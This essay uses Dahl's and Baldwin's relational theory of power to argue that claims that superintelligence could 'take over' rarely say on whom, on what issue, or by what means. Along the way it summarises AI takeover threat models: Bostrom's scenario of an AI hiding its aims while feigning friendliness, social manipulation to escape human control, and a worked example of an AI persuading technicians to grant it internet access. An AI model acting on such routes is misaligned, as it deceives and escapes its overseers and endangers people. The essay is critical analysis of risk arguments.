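# Unspecified scope and domain in claims that superintelligence would be powerful

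## Power as a relation between particular parties

"A superintelligence would be able to take over" is a claim about power, and versions of it are common in writing on AI risk. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to planning and reading people's intentions. The claim is about what such a system could do, so it can be true even if none exists.

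The claim that a superintelligence could "take over" is harder to test than the claim that a lift can carry eight people, because it doesn't specify what would be taken over, from whom, or how. The target could be one company's computers, a national government, or every government. The people in control might or might not be on their guard, and the superintelligence might use persuasion, hacking, or force. Someone might think that a superintelligence would easily gain control of the laboratory that built it but would probably fail against three nuclear-armed states. It isn't clear whether that person accepts or rejects the claim. Political scientists had the same problem with claims about presidents and great powers, and they developed a vocabulary for dealing with it in the second half of the twentieth century.

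### Stocks and relations

The older approach treats power as a quantity that an actor holds. *Power and International Relations*, by the political scientist David Baldwin, recounts that eighteenth-century writers on statecraft thought they could measure a state's power from its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. Twentieth-century textbooks continued this approach with lists of the "elements of national power", and some balance-of-power theorists still add up such elements to rank states.

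On the relational view, power exists between actors. A has power over B when something A does causes, or could cause, at least part of a change in what B does, thinks or feels. Stefano Guzzini's *Power analysis* (2010) retells an example from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in which a sentry levels his gun at an unarmed intruder and orders him to halt, and the intruder halts. Whether the gun made him halt depends on what he values. If he is himself a soldier and stopped because soldiers obey sentries, the gun made no difference, and nobody could have found that out by inspecting it.

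Guzzini also warns against confusing "relational" with "relative". Relative power is still a stock, minus the other side's stock. Superintelligence is defined in relative terms, by comparing the system's abilities with ours: it outperforms every human at nearly every cognitive task. It takes a further argument to show what such a system could get a particular human to do.

Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) notes that many scholars would date the relational view of power to 1950, when the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan published *Power and Society*. Lasswell and Kaplan studied dealings between persons rather than abstract institutions. Lasswell's list of the things people value makes a similar distinction. As *Lasswell's Value Theory* summarizes it, wealth, skill and enlightenment are stocks, which a person can have alone, while power,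 respect and affection are relations, in which one person defers to another. A superintelligence has skill by definition, and probably enlightenment too, but on this classification it has power only if others defer to it.

Seven years later, Robert Dahl of Yale gave the idea the form that most later writers start from. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but anyone who heard him claim credit would think he was mad. Then a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead orders the cars to turn, and they turn. The policeman has power over the drivers and Dahl has none, because only the policeman's drivers would otherwise have done something else. For Dahl, then, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Baldwin thinks this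 definition is far more widely accepted than any other. He also counts Dahl's 1968 encyclopedia entry on power among the works that require a claim about power to name both the people influenced and the issue.

Dahl also required that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between the two. To show why timing matters, he described a company whose president announces policies that his top officials immediately carry out. The president seems to be in charge until someone discovers that the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to him beforehand.

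Dahl limited the relation to human beings, partly to keep the task manageable. His actors are persons, groups, offices, governments and nation-states, not machines. The omission matters little, because his measure of power requires only an A that can act or refrain from acting and a B that can respond, and Dahl states that the measure does not depend on A's intent. So one can ask how much power a superintelligence would have over a cabinet of ministers without first deciding whether the superintelligence wants anything.

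### The parts of a power claim

Dahl remarks that saying the President has power over Congress conveys something, but not much that is useful. A fuller statement has several parts, most of which can be illustrated with the example of a head teacher.

The scope of her power is the set of issues or kinds of behaviour on which she has it. She can decide when pupils arrive and what they wear, but not when they go to bed. The domain is the people over whom she has power, in this case the pupils of her own school but not those of the school across the road. Weight is how reliably her influence works. If she tells pupils in a noisy corridor to be quiet and they go quiet nine times in ten, her power there has a lot of weight. Baldwin illustrates weight with two countries in trade talks, one with a 30 per cent chance of achieving its aims and the other with a 90 per cent chance.

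An actor's means are the things she does to exert influence, such as, in a school, giving a warning in assembly or sending a letter home. Both the actor and the people she influences bear costs. A detention takes up a teacher's afternoon as well as the pupil's, and a rule about shoes is easier to obey than a rule about hair. Some theorists, including the economist John Harsanyi, would attribute more power to an actor who gets the same result at lower cost.

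A power resource is anything an actor can use to influence others in a specified situation. A head teacher's right to give detentions is a resource for influencing a pupil who wants to go home, but not for influencing a builder who is late with the new roof. Dahl calls an actor's resources the "base" and stresses that the base is inert until somebody exploits it. A president's control over appointments is part of his base, and promising a judgeship to a particular senator is a means of exploiting it.

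Fungibility is the degree to which a resource useful for one purpose or target is useful for others. Money is the standard example of a highly fungible resource, since the same banknote can buy a haircut, a meal or a book, whereas a concert ticket only admits its holder to one concert. Baldwin's 1979 article roughly ranks political resources by fungibility, with money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. Fungibility does not depend on how much of a resource someone has. A rich man can buy more than a poor man because he has more dollars, but Baldwin points out that each dollar is no more fungible than a poor man's.

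"Domain" needs a warning. Writers on AI regularly use it for a field of activity such as biology, persuasion or hacking, so that a system "superhuman in many domains" is one with many skills. That phrase names nobody whom the system can influence. In power analysis the domain consists of people, organisations or states, and a system could be superhuman in fifty fields and still have a domain of one bored technician. (Dahl's usage in 1957 was different again: he listed "domain" as another word for the base. The sense that Baldwin uses, which is about the people, is the one to keep in mind.)

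### Putting a number on it

Dahl's definition contains a comparison between what B does when A acts and what B would have done anyway. He turns this into a measure, which he labels M, after the German *Macht*:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Dahl gives the example of a student called Jones, who has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, and M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98. The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant in Jones's life has changed. M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would otherwise never do. M can also be negative. A father has what Dahl calls negative power if asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn makes the son go swimming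 instead.

An actor can have a high probability of getting what it wants because it has influence, or because it wants what would have happened anyway. Baldwin defines weight as a plain probability, so a country with a 90 per cent chance of achieving its aims in trade talks scores well on that definition. Dahl's measure subtracts the probability of the same outcome without the actor's intervention. If the other side was already likely to concede, and the chance would have been 85 per cent with no negotiators in the room, the negotiators score 0.05.

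An adviser to a legislative committee can have power over it on one bill and none on another, even if she is equally eloquent on both. Suppose a housing bill has a 0.3 chance of passing if she stays silent and a 0.8 chance if she speaks for it. Her power over the committee on that bill is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If a transport bill has a 0.3 chance whether she stays silent or speaks for it, her power over the committee on that bill is zero.

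Averaging the adviser's effects on the two bills, 0.5 for housing and 0 for transport, gives 0.25. This average counts the bills equally, but no fact about her or the committee determines how much each should count, and the choice of weights can change which adviser ranks higher. Suppose a rival adviser can raise the housing bill's chance of passing by only 0.1 and the transport bill's by 0.3. With equal weights, he averages 0.2 and she ranks higher. If transport counts three times as much as housing, he scores 0.25 and she scores 0.125. (They tie when housing gets three sevenths of the total weight.) Both rankings are arithmetically correct, so there is no answer to which adviser is more powerful until someone names the bill or says how much each bill counts.

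Dahl thinks this difficulty is quite general. In his example, he can get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Deciding who has more power would require combining the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale, and Dahl sees no valid way to do that. A researcher can decide to treat two cases as comparable, but the grounds for doing so come from the purpose of the study, not from the concept of power.

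Dahl, working with James March and David Nasatir, tried a version of the measure by ranking 34 United States senators on their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Senator McCarran ranked seventh on tax and last on foreign policy, while Senator Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy and ranked near the bottom on tax. Only three senators were in the top group on both.

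Dahl explains that these rankings are weaker evidence than they look. No systematic record existed of what senators did before each vote, so the researchers used each senator's vote to infer which side he had worked for. A senator who made no attempt to influence his colleagues, but guessed the majority's position and voted with it every time, would have ranked at the top. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. Anyone who judged a machine's power by how often events went the way it favoured would face the same problem, because a machine that predicted events well enough could appear to control them.

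Dahl's later study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), avoided this problem by counting the proposals each person successfully initiated. It covered urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the most influential people were different in each. Bachrach and Baratz objected that a count of proposals overlooks the people who keep a proposal from ever coming up. This is a fair objection to the count, because an adviser who quietly gets a rent bill dropped before the committee sees it has exercised power that a table of bills put to a vote would miss. Dahl's definition of power still covers the case if the response is specified as "the committee considers the rent bill".

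A more thorough objection is that direct control of one actor by another is only one kind of power. Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall distinguish four kinds in *Power in International Politics* (2005). Two of the others are control at a distance through institutional rules, and the social processes that make actors what they are. They object partly that Dahl hides such cases by insisting on a connection between A and B. Baldwin replies in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) that Dahl's concept allows for indirect and slow influence, and requires neither compulsion nor a loser for every winner. Barnett and Duvall still seem right that much of social life shapes people without any identifiable A. But in the claim "a superintelligence would be able to take over", the superintelligence is an identifiable A, so Dahl's concept is the natural one to use for claims of that form.

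If an adviser's M is at least as high as her rival's on every bill, and higher on one, she ranks as more powerful under any positive weights, so nobody needs to weight the bills. Someone who believes in takeover may well think that a superintelligence would stand in this position towards every human being. That claim would have to hold for a very large number of outcomes, and it would only establish rank. An adviser can rank highest and still have little influence. If she adds two percentage points to the chance of every bill, where her rivals add one, she is the most powerful adviser and still loses most of her votes.

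## Baldwin's argument for naming the issue and the target

### Why strong states lose to weak ones

A state that outranks all its rivals can still lose, just as the highest-ranked adviser can still lose most of her votes. Baldwin thought scholars, journalists and politicians had remarked on this so often that it deserved a name, and he called it the "paradox of unrealized power". His examples came from the news of the 1960s and 1970s. The United States could not achieve its goals in Vietnam against a much weaker enemy, Arab governments defied it, and Israel, a tiny ally, greatly influenced its foreign policy.

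Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), a think-tank paper on the limits of military force, makes the same complaint, that the United States has overwhelming military superiority but has repeatedly failed to turn it into political success. The paper recalls Madeleine Albright asking a sceptical Colin Powell in 1993 what the point was of having such a superb military if the country couldn't use it.

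Baldwin considers two explanations for why an actor with apparently ample resources loses. In the conversion explanation, the actor had the means to win but used them badly through incompetence, timidity or bad luck. People who favour it say that the Arabs had tanks but didn't know how to use them, or that the Americans had bombs but lacked the will. In the wrong-setting explanation, the mistake was the analyst's, who assumed that resources useful in one situation would be equally useful in another. Baldwin compares the first case to playing good cards poorly and the second to holding a great bridge hand in a game of poker.

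One of his cases is the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. The United States had planes loaded with nuclear weapons, which may well have helped to deter a nuclear attack on American cities, but these planes were no use for rescuing a ship at short notice. We can explain this without assuming that the pilots lacked skill or the president lacked nerve.

### From resources to settings

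Baldwin argues for the wrong-setting explanation by starting from the usual definition of a power resource as a means of influencing others. Almost anything could influence somebody to do something in some situation, so the definition excludes very little until someone describes the situation. Baldwin points out that a pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, while getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Diplomatic pressure may win a minor vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but making a country give up a claim to land may take force. Before the nineteenth century, neither oil nor uranium was a power resource, because nobody had a use for them.

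Harold and Margaret Sprout, who studied international politics, argued that claims about power need a policy-contingency framework, which specifies who is trying to get whom to do what, and when, where and by what means. Baldwin treats this demand as roughly equivalent to Dahl's demand for scope and domain. The framework can be hypothetical. For example, one can ask whether Canada could get the United States to drop a particular tariff even if no Canadian government has ever tried.

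The next premise is that political resources have low fungibility. If they worked like money, an analyst could leave the framework out. Baldwin observes in *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971) that economists discussing purchasing power likewise rarely say which purchases they mean. The owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack would find it much harder to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World.

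Baldwin thinks an asset in one setting can be a liability in another, so an analyst can't account for low fungibility just by adding up a state's resources and applying a discount for use outside their usual setting. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. A country's nuclear weapons make it harder for one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. In a military example that Baldwin takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, weapons suited to striking first can weaken a country's ability to deter, because an enemy who expects to lose his missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early. In cases like these Dahl's M is negative, and having more of the resource can make things worse.

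Baldwin concludes from these premises that anyone who makes a claim about power must state, or at least clearly imply, its scope and domain. He denies that this makes prediction harder. A person who is asked whether an architect has enough raw materials will give a better answer after learning whether the architect plans to build a birdhouse or a cathedral.

The words "or at least clearly imply" make the demand easier to meet. A football commentator who calls one team stronger doesn't need to add that he means at football. An analyst also doesn't have to examine every possible case. The Sprouts admitted that a complete survey of which states could do what to which others would include millions of combinations, but they thought most of these, such as a military confrontation between Canada and the United States, were too remote to consider. Baldwin adds that an analyst can define the framework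 as broadly or as narrowly as the purpose requires. Defining it reveals assumptions that theorists tend to leave unstated. His example is the assumption, common in writing on the balance of power, that a state's power is its capacity to win wars.

The premise about resources is hard to deny, since it follows from the usual definition. The premise about fungibility is an empirical claim, and Baldwin supports it with examples rather than a count of cases. Examples of upsets are a biased sample, because people seldom write articles about a strong state getting its way with a weak one. They therefore don't show how often strength predicts the result. The New Haven and United Nations examples do show that the same resource can help in one setting and harm in another, which makes it unsafe to rely on a total of someone's resources alone. They don't show that such reversals are common, and Baldwin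 presents low fungibility as a working assumption that evidence could modify.

### Why blame the analyst?

Both explanations can apply to the same failure, since a general can choose the wrong weapon and then use it badly. Baldwin still prefers the wrong-setting explanation, for two reasons.

One of Baldwin's objections to the conversion explanation is that it lets analysts excuse any overestimate of a state's resources, since they can always say that its leaders were incompetent or weren't really trying. He imagines an analyst who blames poor leadership when a country loses World War III despite its huge stocks of smog, asses' jawbones and two-headed goats. He points out that people often said the same about Vietnam, where the resources were nuclear weapons and soldiers. Baldwin thinks analysts should include the probability of successful conversion when they estimate what a state can do.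 An estimate of what the state probably will do should also include the likelihood that it will commit itself.

This seems right about excuses, but sometimes an actor really is unlucky. In his 1971 article, Baldwin himself compares two nations. One raises the chance of the response it wants from 0.1 to 0.9 and still fails, while the other raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 and succeeds. The nation that failed had eight times as much effect on the chance of getting its desired response, so an analyst who had called it powerful would not have been wrong.

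The other qualification is that the wrong-setting explanation can also serve as an excuse. After any failure, an analyst can find a feature of the setting he hadn't allowed for, such as the terrain or the enemy's religion, and say his estimate was meant for somewhere else. He can guard against both excuses by writing down the setting and the probability before the attempt. So this reason supports specifying claims in advance more than it supports one account of why past claims failed.

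Baldwin's other reason is that the conversion explanation directs attention to the wrong party. Suppose A threatens to beat B unless B does something, and B refuses. An analyst who thinks in terms of conversion will ask whether A made the threat clumsily. Baldwin would have the analyst examine B, who may turn out to be a masochist, in which case the threat would have failed however well A delivered it. On this approach, A's skill is a resource like any other, and its value depends on the setting.

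### Knorr's distinction and Cline's formula

The political economist Klaus Knorr distinguished "putative" power from "actualized" power. Putative power consists of capabilities that a state can accumulate and use to make effective threats. Actualized power is the effect on another state, and Knorr thought that the other state's perceptions and values help determine whether putative power becomes actualized. Baldwin replies that the target matters earlier, because whether a capability permits an effective threat already depends on whom the actor would be threatening. If the target is a masochist, the actor never had the putative power to influence him by threatening a beating. Baldwin would prefer to distinguish potential effects from actual ones, because both are effects on somebody.

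This reply applies directly to the claim that a superintelligence "would be able to" take over. Baldwin holds that statements about potential power have to specify scope and domain just as much as statements about actual power do, even when the events they describe have not happened yet.

He finds the opposite approach in *World Power Assessment* (1975), by Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. Cline measured the power of forty nations with a formula:

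Pp = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Pp is perceived power, C is "critical mass" (population plus territory), E is economic capability, M is military capability, S is strategic purpose, and W is the will to pursue a national strategy. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5.

Baldwin notes that Cline, much like Dahl, defines power as something one government has over another, but Cline's formula doesn't include the other government. The Soviet Union's score of 67.5 therefore applies equally to its dealings with Finland and with China, and to trade as well as war.

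The plus signs also imply that a country short of military points can make up for it with economic points at a fixed rate, whatever it is trying to do. Guzzini explains that overall indexes of this kind depend on fungibility, because analysts can combine different resources into one total only if the resources can replace one another without losing much of their value.

Cline's views about policy enter through the S term, which stands for strategy. According to Baldwin, Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for international aggrandizement, and scored the Soviet Union at 0.8 and the United States at 0.3. For example, suppose two countries each have 50 points for population, territory, economy and armed forces, and each scores 0.5 for will. With 0.3 for strategy, a country's power is 50 × 0.8 = 40. With 0.8 for strategy, it is 50 × 1.3 = 65. The second country is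 rated more than 60 per cent more powerful only because it has a clearer plan for expansion. Such a plan might help a country to seize a province, but it would probably hurt a country that wanted its neighbours to sign a trade agreement.

Near the end of the book, Cline describes the strategy he would like the United States to follow and admits that it was implicit in the earlier pages, so he already had a policy-contingency framework in mind. Readers who disagreed with his strategy could not tell from the score alone how much of it to reject.

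### Can military force work like money?

Theorists have claimed general usefulness for military force more often than for any other resource. Cline called war the "true end game" of international politics, and the political scientist Robert Gilpin called force the ultimate form of power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were more sceptical about force, but they too wrote in 1977 that the state with superior military force will prevail if nothing constrains the choice of instruments.

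In 1979, Baldwin disputed the claim that force is the "ultimate" form of power, because it presupposes a single scale for ranking all kinds of power, which he thinks does not exist. He doubts that American threats of force in 1973 worked better than the Arab oil embargo. He also suggests that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 may have caused lasting resentment and made Eastern Europe harder to dominate, though he says he does not want to overstate this. Even within military affairs, he prefers to distinguish different kinds of power for nuclear, conventional and guerrilla war.

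The dispute resumed in the 1990s in the journal *Security Studies*. The political scientist Robert Art argued for the fungibility of force in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art responded in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

Defenders of the fungibility of force can appeal to bargains between states, which is more plausible than claiming that bombs win mayoral elections. A country that protects an ally can hint that its protection depends on the ally's cooperation over trade, and so use its soldiers to gain trade terms that they could not seize by force. Force can also have consequences well beyond the battlefield, since the winner of a war may be able to write the commercial rules afterwards. Both points suggest that Baldwin's more comic examples understate how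 far military strength can reach.

The effect of force still depends on the target. In trade talks, a hint about protection may move an ally that fears its neighbours, but it will do little to a country that feels safe, and it may drive a proud ally to look for another protector. Anyone who explains how force gets results in trade talks therefore has to say which ally is involved, what it fears and what it is being asked for, which is most of a policy-contingency framework. Baldwin's demand to name the issue and the target would be pointless only if force worked on nearly everyone about nearly everything, as money does in a shop. Showing that force is useful in more settings than he allowed falls well short of showing that.

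### What recent guidance recommends

At least one recent guide to measuring national power adopts most of what Baldwin asked for. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that a single quantity of national power existing in the abstract makes little or no sense. He recommends that analysts divide the subject up by issue. For each resource they should ask how likely it is to produce what kind of effect, under what conditions and at what cost. They should also spell out who the other actors are and what period they have in mind. (He calls the issue the "domain" and the range of actors the "scope", the reverse of Baldwin's usage, and acknowledges the difference in a note.)

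Kitchen makes a similar point to Baldwin's with newer examples. In 2014 a routine revision of Nigeria's statistics raised its GDP by 89 per cent overnight. By many formulas for national power, Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, which no serious scholar would believe. Kitchen also compares a power resource to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. The whiskey can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker.

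He doesn't fully follow Baldwin. He allows analysts to add resources together within a narrow issue, especially an economic one where money provides a common unit. He also writes of "converting" an advantage into influence, which is close to the two-stage picture that Baldwin criticised in Knorr. And he says that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, either in that relationship or in "a more general assessment". The claim about the relationship is defensible, because losing doesn't prove that an actor had little effect. The claim about a general assessment is harder to reconcile with his own view that power has no meaningful total.

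One guide can't show what analysts in general now accept. Kitchen says that analysts rarely, if ever, do rigorous issue-by-issue analysis, and that governments are tempted to use dashboards of weighted scores instead.

### Intelligence as the skill of playing any hand

Baldwin was writing about states, whose resources include territory, oil and tanks. A defender of takeover claims can object that intelligence is different because it is the skill with which an actor uses everything else it has. A superintelligence with a bridge hand at a poker table would notice that the game was poker and play the cards as well as anyone could. Working out which resources suit which setting is a large part of being intelligent, so the wrong-setting explanation would hardly ever apply to a superintelligence.

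In Cline's formula, strategy and will multiply everything inside the first pair of brackets. The defender uses intelligence as a multiplier in the same way and gives it a very high value. This only helps if the quantity inside the brackets is above zero, so the objection assumes that it is. For Baldwin, that means the actor has something that could affect this target on this issue.

Baldwin's own answer, that skill is just another resource, is weaker than it may seem, because it leaves open how fungible intelligence is. Money is a resource too, and it is highly fungible. A general ability to choose the right tool for the job is a good candidate for being useful almost everywhere. The masochist example is also inconclusive. A is committed to threatening a beating, so he can show skill only in how he delivers the threat. A cleverer A would find out that B is a masochist and try something else,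 perhaps a bribe. The example shows that skill in carrying out a bad plan is worthless, but the defender means skill in choosing plans, which would have helped A.

Still, A can only choose among things he is able to do, and B has to care about at least one of them. A can't bribe B if he has no money. Baldwin's other point is that the estimate should include the chance of successful conversion. That chance has two parts: the chance that some workable approach to the target exists, and the chance that the actor finds it and carries it out if it does. Suppose the first is 0.3 and a competent human manages the second half the time. The human then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and an actor with perfect skill succeeds with probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Perfect skill doubles the chance of success, but the attempt will still probably fail. If a workable approach exists with probability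 0.95, the same improvement in skill raises the chance from 0.475 to 0.95. The defender may be right that a superintelligence would convert resources almost perfectly, but would still need to say whether the target is more like the first case or the second.

The defender can reply that the 0.3 isn't fixed, because an intelligent actor may create new approaches. Baldwin's remark about uranium supports this, since uranium became a power resource only after people had learned what to do with it. A list of European states' resources in 1800 would have left it out, and a list of the approaches open to a superintelligence, written by less intelligent people, might have similar gaps. I think this is the defender's best point, and it should make anyone cautious about declaring that no workable approach exists. But the target still matters, because uranium gave states a new means of deterring attack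 and very little help with electing a Secretary-General.

Baldwin ranks information and money high among resources, which gives the defender some further help, since a superintelligence would presumably be very good at getting information and could probably earn money. But he also says that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is in economic life, and that both information and money can become liabilities. For example, people stop confiding in a colleague who is known to read everyone's mail, and a negotiator with a reputation for outwitting everybody may find that nobody will meet him. A superintelligence has far more intelligence than we do, but, as with the rich man's dollars, the amount doesn't determine whether it can influence a given person on a given matter.

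The number of attempts also matters. Suppose any one of ten technicians could give a system access to the internet, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of being persuadable. If the system can approach all ten, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If the first technician to refuse raises the alarm and the others stop listening, a system that picks its first target at random has only a 0.3 chance. If it could tell beforehand who was persuadable, it would approach one of those people first, and its chance would again be about 0.97. So even with the target and the issue both named, the system's chance of success depends on how much it could find out about the technicians before approaching any of them.

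## What claims about superintelligence leave out

It is easy to say who ten invented technicians are and what the system is trying to get from them. Published claims about superintelligence cover many more people and much more than internet access. The five claims below, all by authors who take the danger seriously, show how much such claims usually specify. Each can be checked for the same six details: who acts, on whom, on what issue, by what means, how fast, and against what resistance.

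### Five claims in their authors' words

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". Bostrom also describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI reach that level. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists them with their uses. An AI could use intelligence amplification to improve itself, strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to win support and escape human control. It could also use hacking to steal hardware and money, technology research to develop weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity to raise funds.

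Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets a lower bar than superintelligence. It considers systems with "advanced capability", which outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The paper's six-premise argument starts from this condition, and its fifth premise is that, by 2070, power-seeking by such systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

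In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the word "prepotent" a technical meaning and use it instead of "superintelligence" as their starting point. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue from the premises that AI systems will become "extremely powerful" and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They use "extremely powerful" to mean having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival.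 They decline to consider how AI would destroy humanity, because they want sceptics to explain how humanity would survive.

| Claim | Who acts | On whom | Issue or outcome | Means | Time | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, decisive strategic advantage | A state, a project or an AI | Everyone | Everything | Any | Open | Everyone's, by implication |
| Bostrom, cognitive superpowers | An AI | Mostly open | Six fields of skill | The skills themselves | Open | Open; the AI has more skill than the rest of civilization combined |
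| Carlsmith, advanced capability | One AI system, or several together | Open | Tasks that bring "significant power" | Research, hacking, persuasion and others | The world of 2021 | Open; the AI beats the best humans at the tasks |
| Carlsmith, fifth premise | Misaligned AI systems in aggregate | Nearly all humans | Permanent loss of power | Eleven factors and mechanisms, as illustrations | By 2070 | Human correction, defensive AI, rival AI |
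| Critch and Krueger, prepotent AI | Any AI technology | Every group of humans alive at the time | Stopping or reversing a global change | Open, with three examples | From deployment onwards | All humans, even if unanimous |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, book title | A superintelligence built by anyone | Everyone | Death | Open | Open | Open |
| Cappelen and colleagues, "extremely powerful" | AI systems, including ones that terrorists misuse | Humanity | Survival, loosely defined | Deliberately set aside | A few thousand years | A separate question, under "oversight" |

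A definition or a title doesn't have to contain a whole argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story of how extinction might happen, and Bostrom's describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI then comes to do most of that work. Next it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans first. The blanks in the table matter when somebody quotes the definition or the title as if it contained the argument.

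### Everyone and everything

Bostrom's definition of "complete world domination" states both a scope and a domain, namely everything and everyone, though the phrase may look like the vaguest in the table. This makes the claim very demanding, because a single government that the AI couldn't sway on one important issue would refute it. By comparison, hardly any event could refute the claim that a superintelligence would be "very powerful".

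Bostrom's definition doesn't explain how anyone would meet such a demanding standard. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, states the missing step as the proposition that a system intelligent enough compared with its rivals will have a decisive strategic advantage. This is a conversion assumption, an often unstated premise that a given ability will yield a given effect on a given target. It is an extremely broad one, because it goes from relative intelligence to control of everyone without specifying any particular people. Some people who use the term "decisive strategic advantage" recognize the gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions what such an advantage would look like, what level of intelligence it would take, and whether persuasion alone could provide it.

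Even a claim that superintelligence would have power over everyone should specify a time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Bostrom's own historical comparison also shows how much power depends on the issue in dispute. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and he suggests that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would control uranium and the permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The American monopoly did not get him to accept the plan, but it might have had much more effect on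 whether the Soviet Union kept its nuclear factories, if the Americans had been willing to bomb them.

The Americans made no such threat, so the refusal doesn't prove that they lacked the advantage, but it isn't obvious that they had it either. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter argues that the United States could have taken over the world by dropping a few atom bombs without moral constraint. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done so. All three agree about what the bomb could do to a city, but they can't settle whether it amounted to a decisive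 strategic advantage without first agreeing on who would be using it, what they would demand and how much damage Stalin would tolerate.

Bostrom does consider how much harm different means would do. He imagines a country with such a lead in technology that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. He also imagines one that gets other countries to lay down their weapons by persuading most of their people with a brilliant propaganda campaign. This second feat is very different, because the campaign has to work on voters and soldiers rather than on weapons, and some of those people would have good reason to distrust it.

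Total claims also differ in which total outcome they describe. Suppose an AI system governs the whole world, nobody can remove it, and it lets people run their private lives as they please. This is world domination in Bostrom's sense, and humanity has presumably lost its power in Carlsmith's sense. Nobody has died, so it isn't the outcome in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity has survived, because they count extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of personal autonomy as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone.

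Suppose instead that an AI system releases a disease that kills everyone, then breaks down because nobody is left to maintain the power stations. Everyone has died, as the book title predicts, but the AI never dominated anything and might never have been able to. Destroying the world could take much less capability than ruling it, since a ruler has to stay safe from later attacks. Two people could therefore agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it could "take over".

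The book title also claims more than ability, because a system that could kill everyone might not do so. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay with a similar conclusion, puts motive and ability in separate premises. One premise is that systems capable of doing hard science at a human level will, by default, want to kill all humans if they can. Another is that developers will soon scale such systems up until they can do so. Only the second is a claim about power, and it specifies the target and the outcome but not the means.

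### Skills without targets

Bostrom's descriptions of the superpowers have the reverse problem, since they specify abilities but include little about whom those abilities would work on. *Superintelligence 8* counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Like the definition of superintelligence, this standard only compares amounts of skill. An AI could meet it for persuasion and still fail to persuade a particular prime minister to resign.

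Strategizing looks like an exception, because it includes overcoming opposition. An AI with this superpower defeats anyone who opposes it, at least where a good enough strategy exists. But then most of the disagreement about takeover becomes a disagreement about whether any AI could have this superpower, which the list doesn't help resolve.

Economic productivity shows what specifying the target involves. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* discuss an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output. The team would be producing about ten trillion dollars' worth. With a 1,000-fold increase, or about one trillion dollars' worth, he thinks the team would still be smaller than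 the world's militaries.

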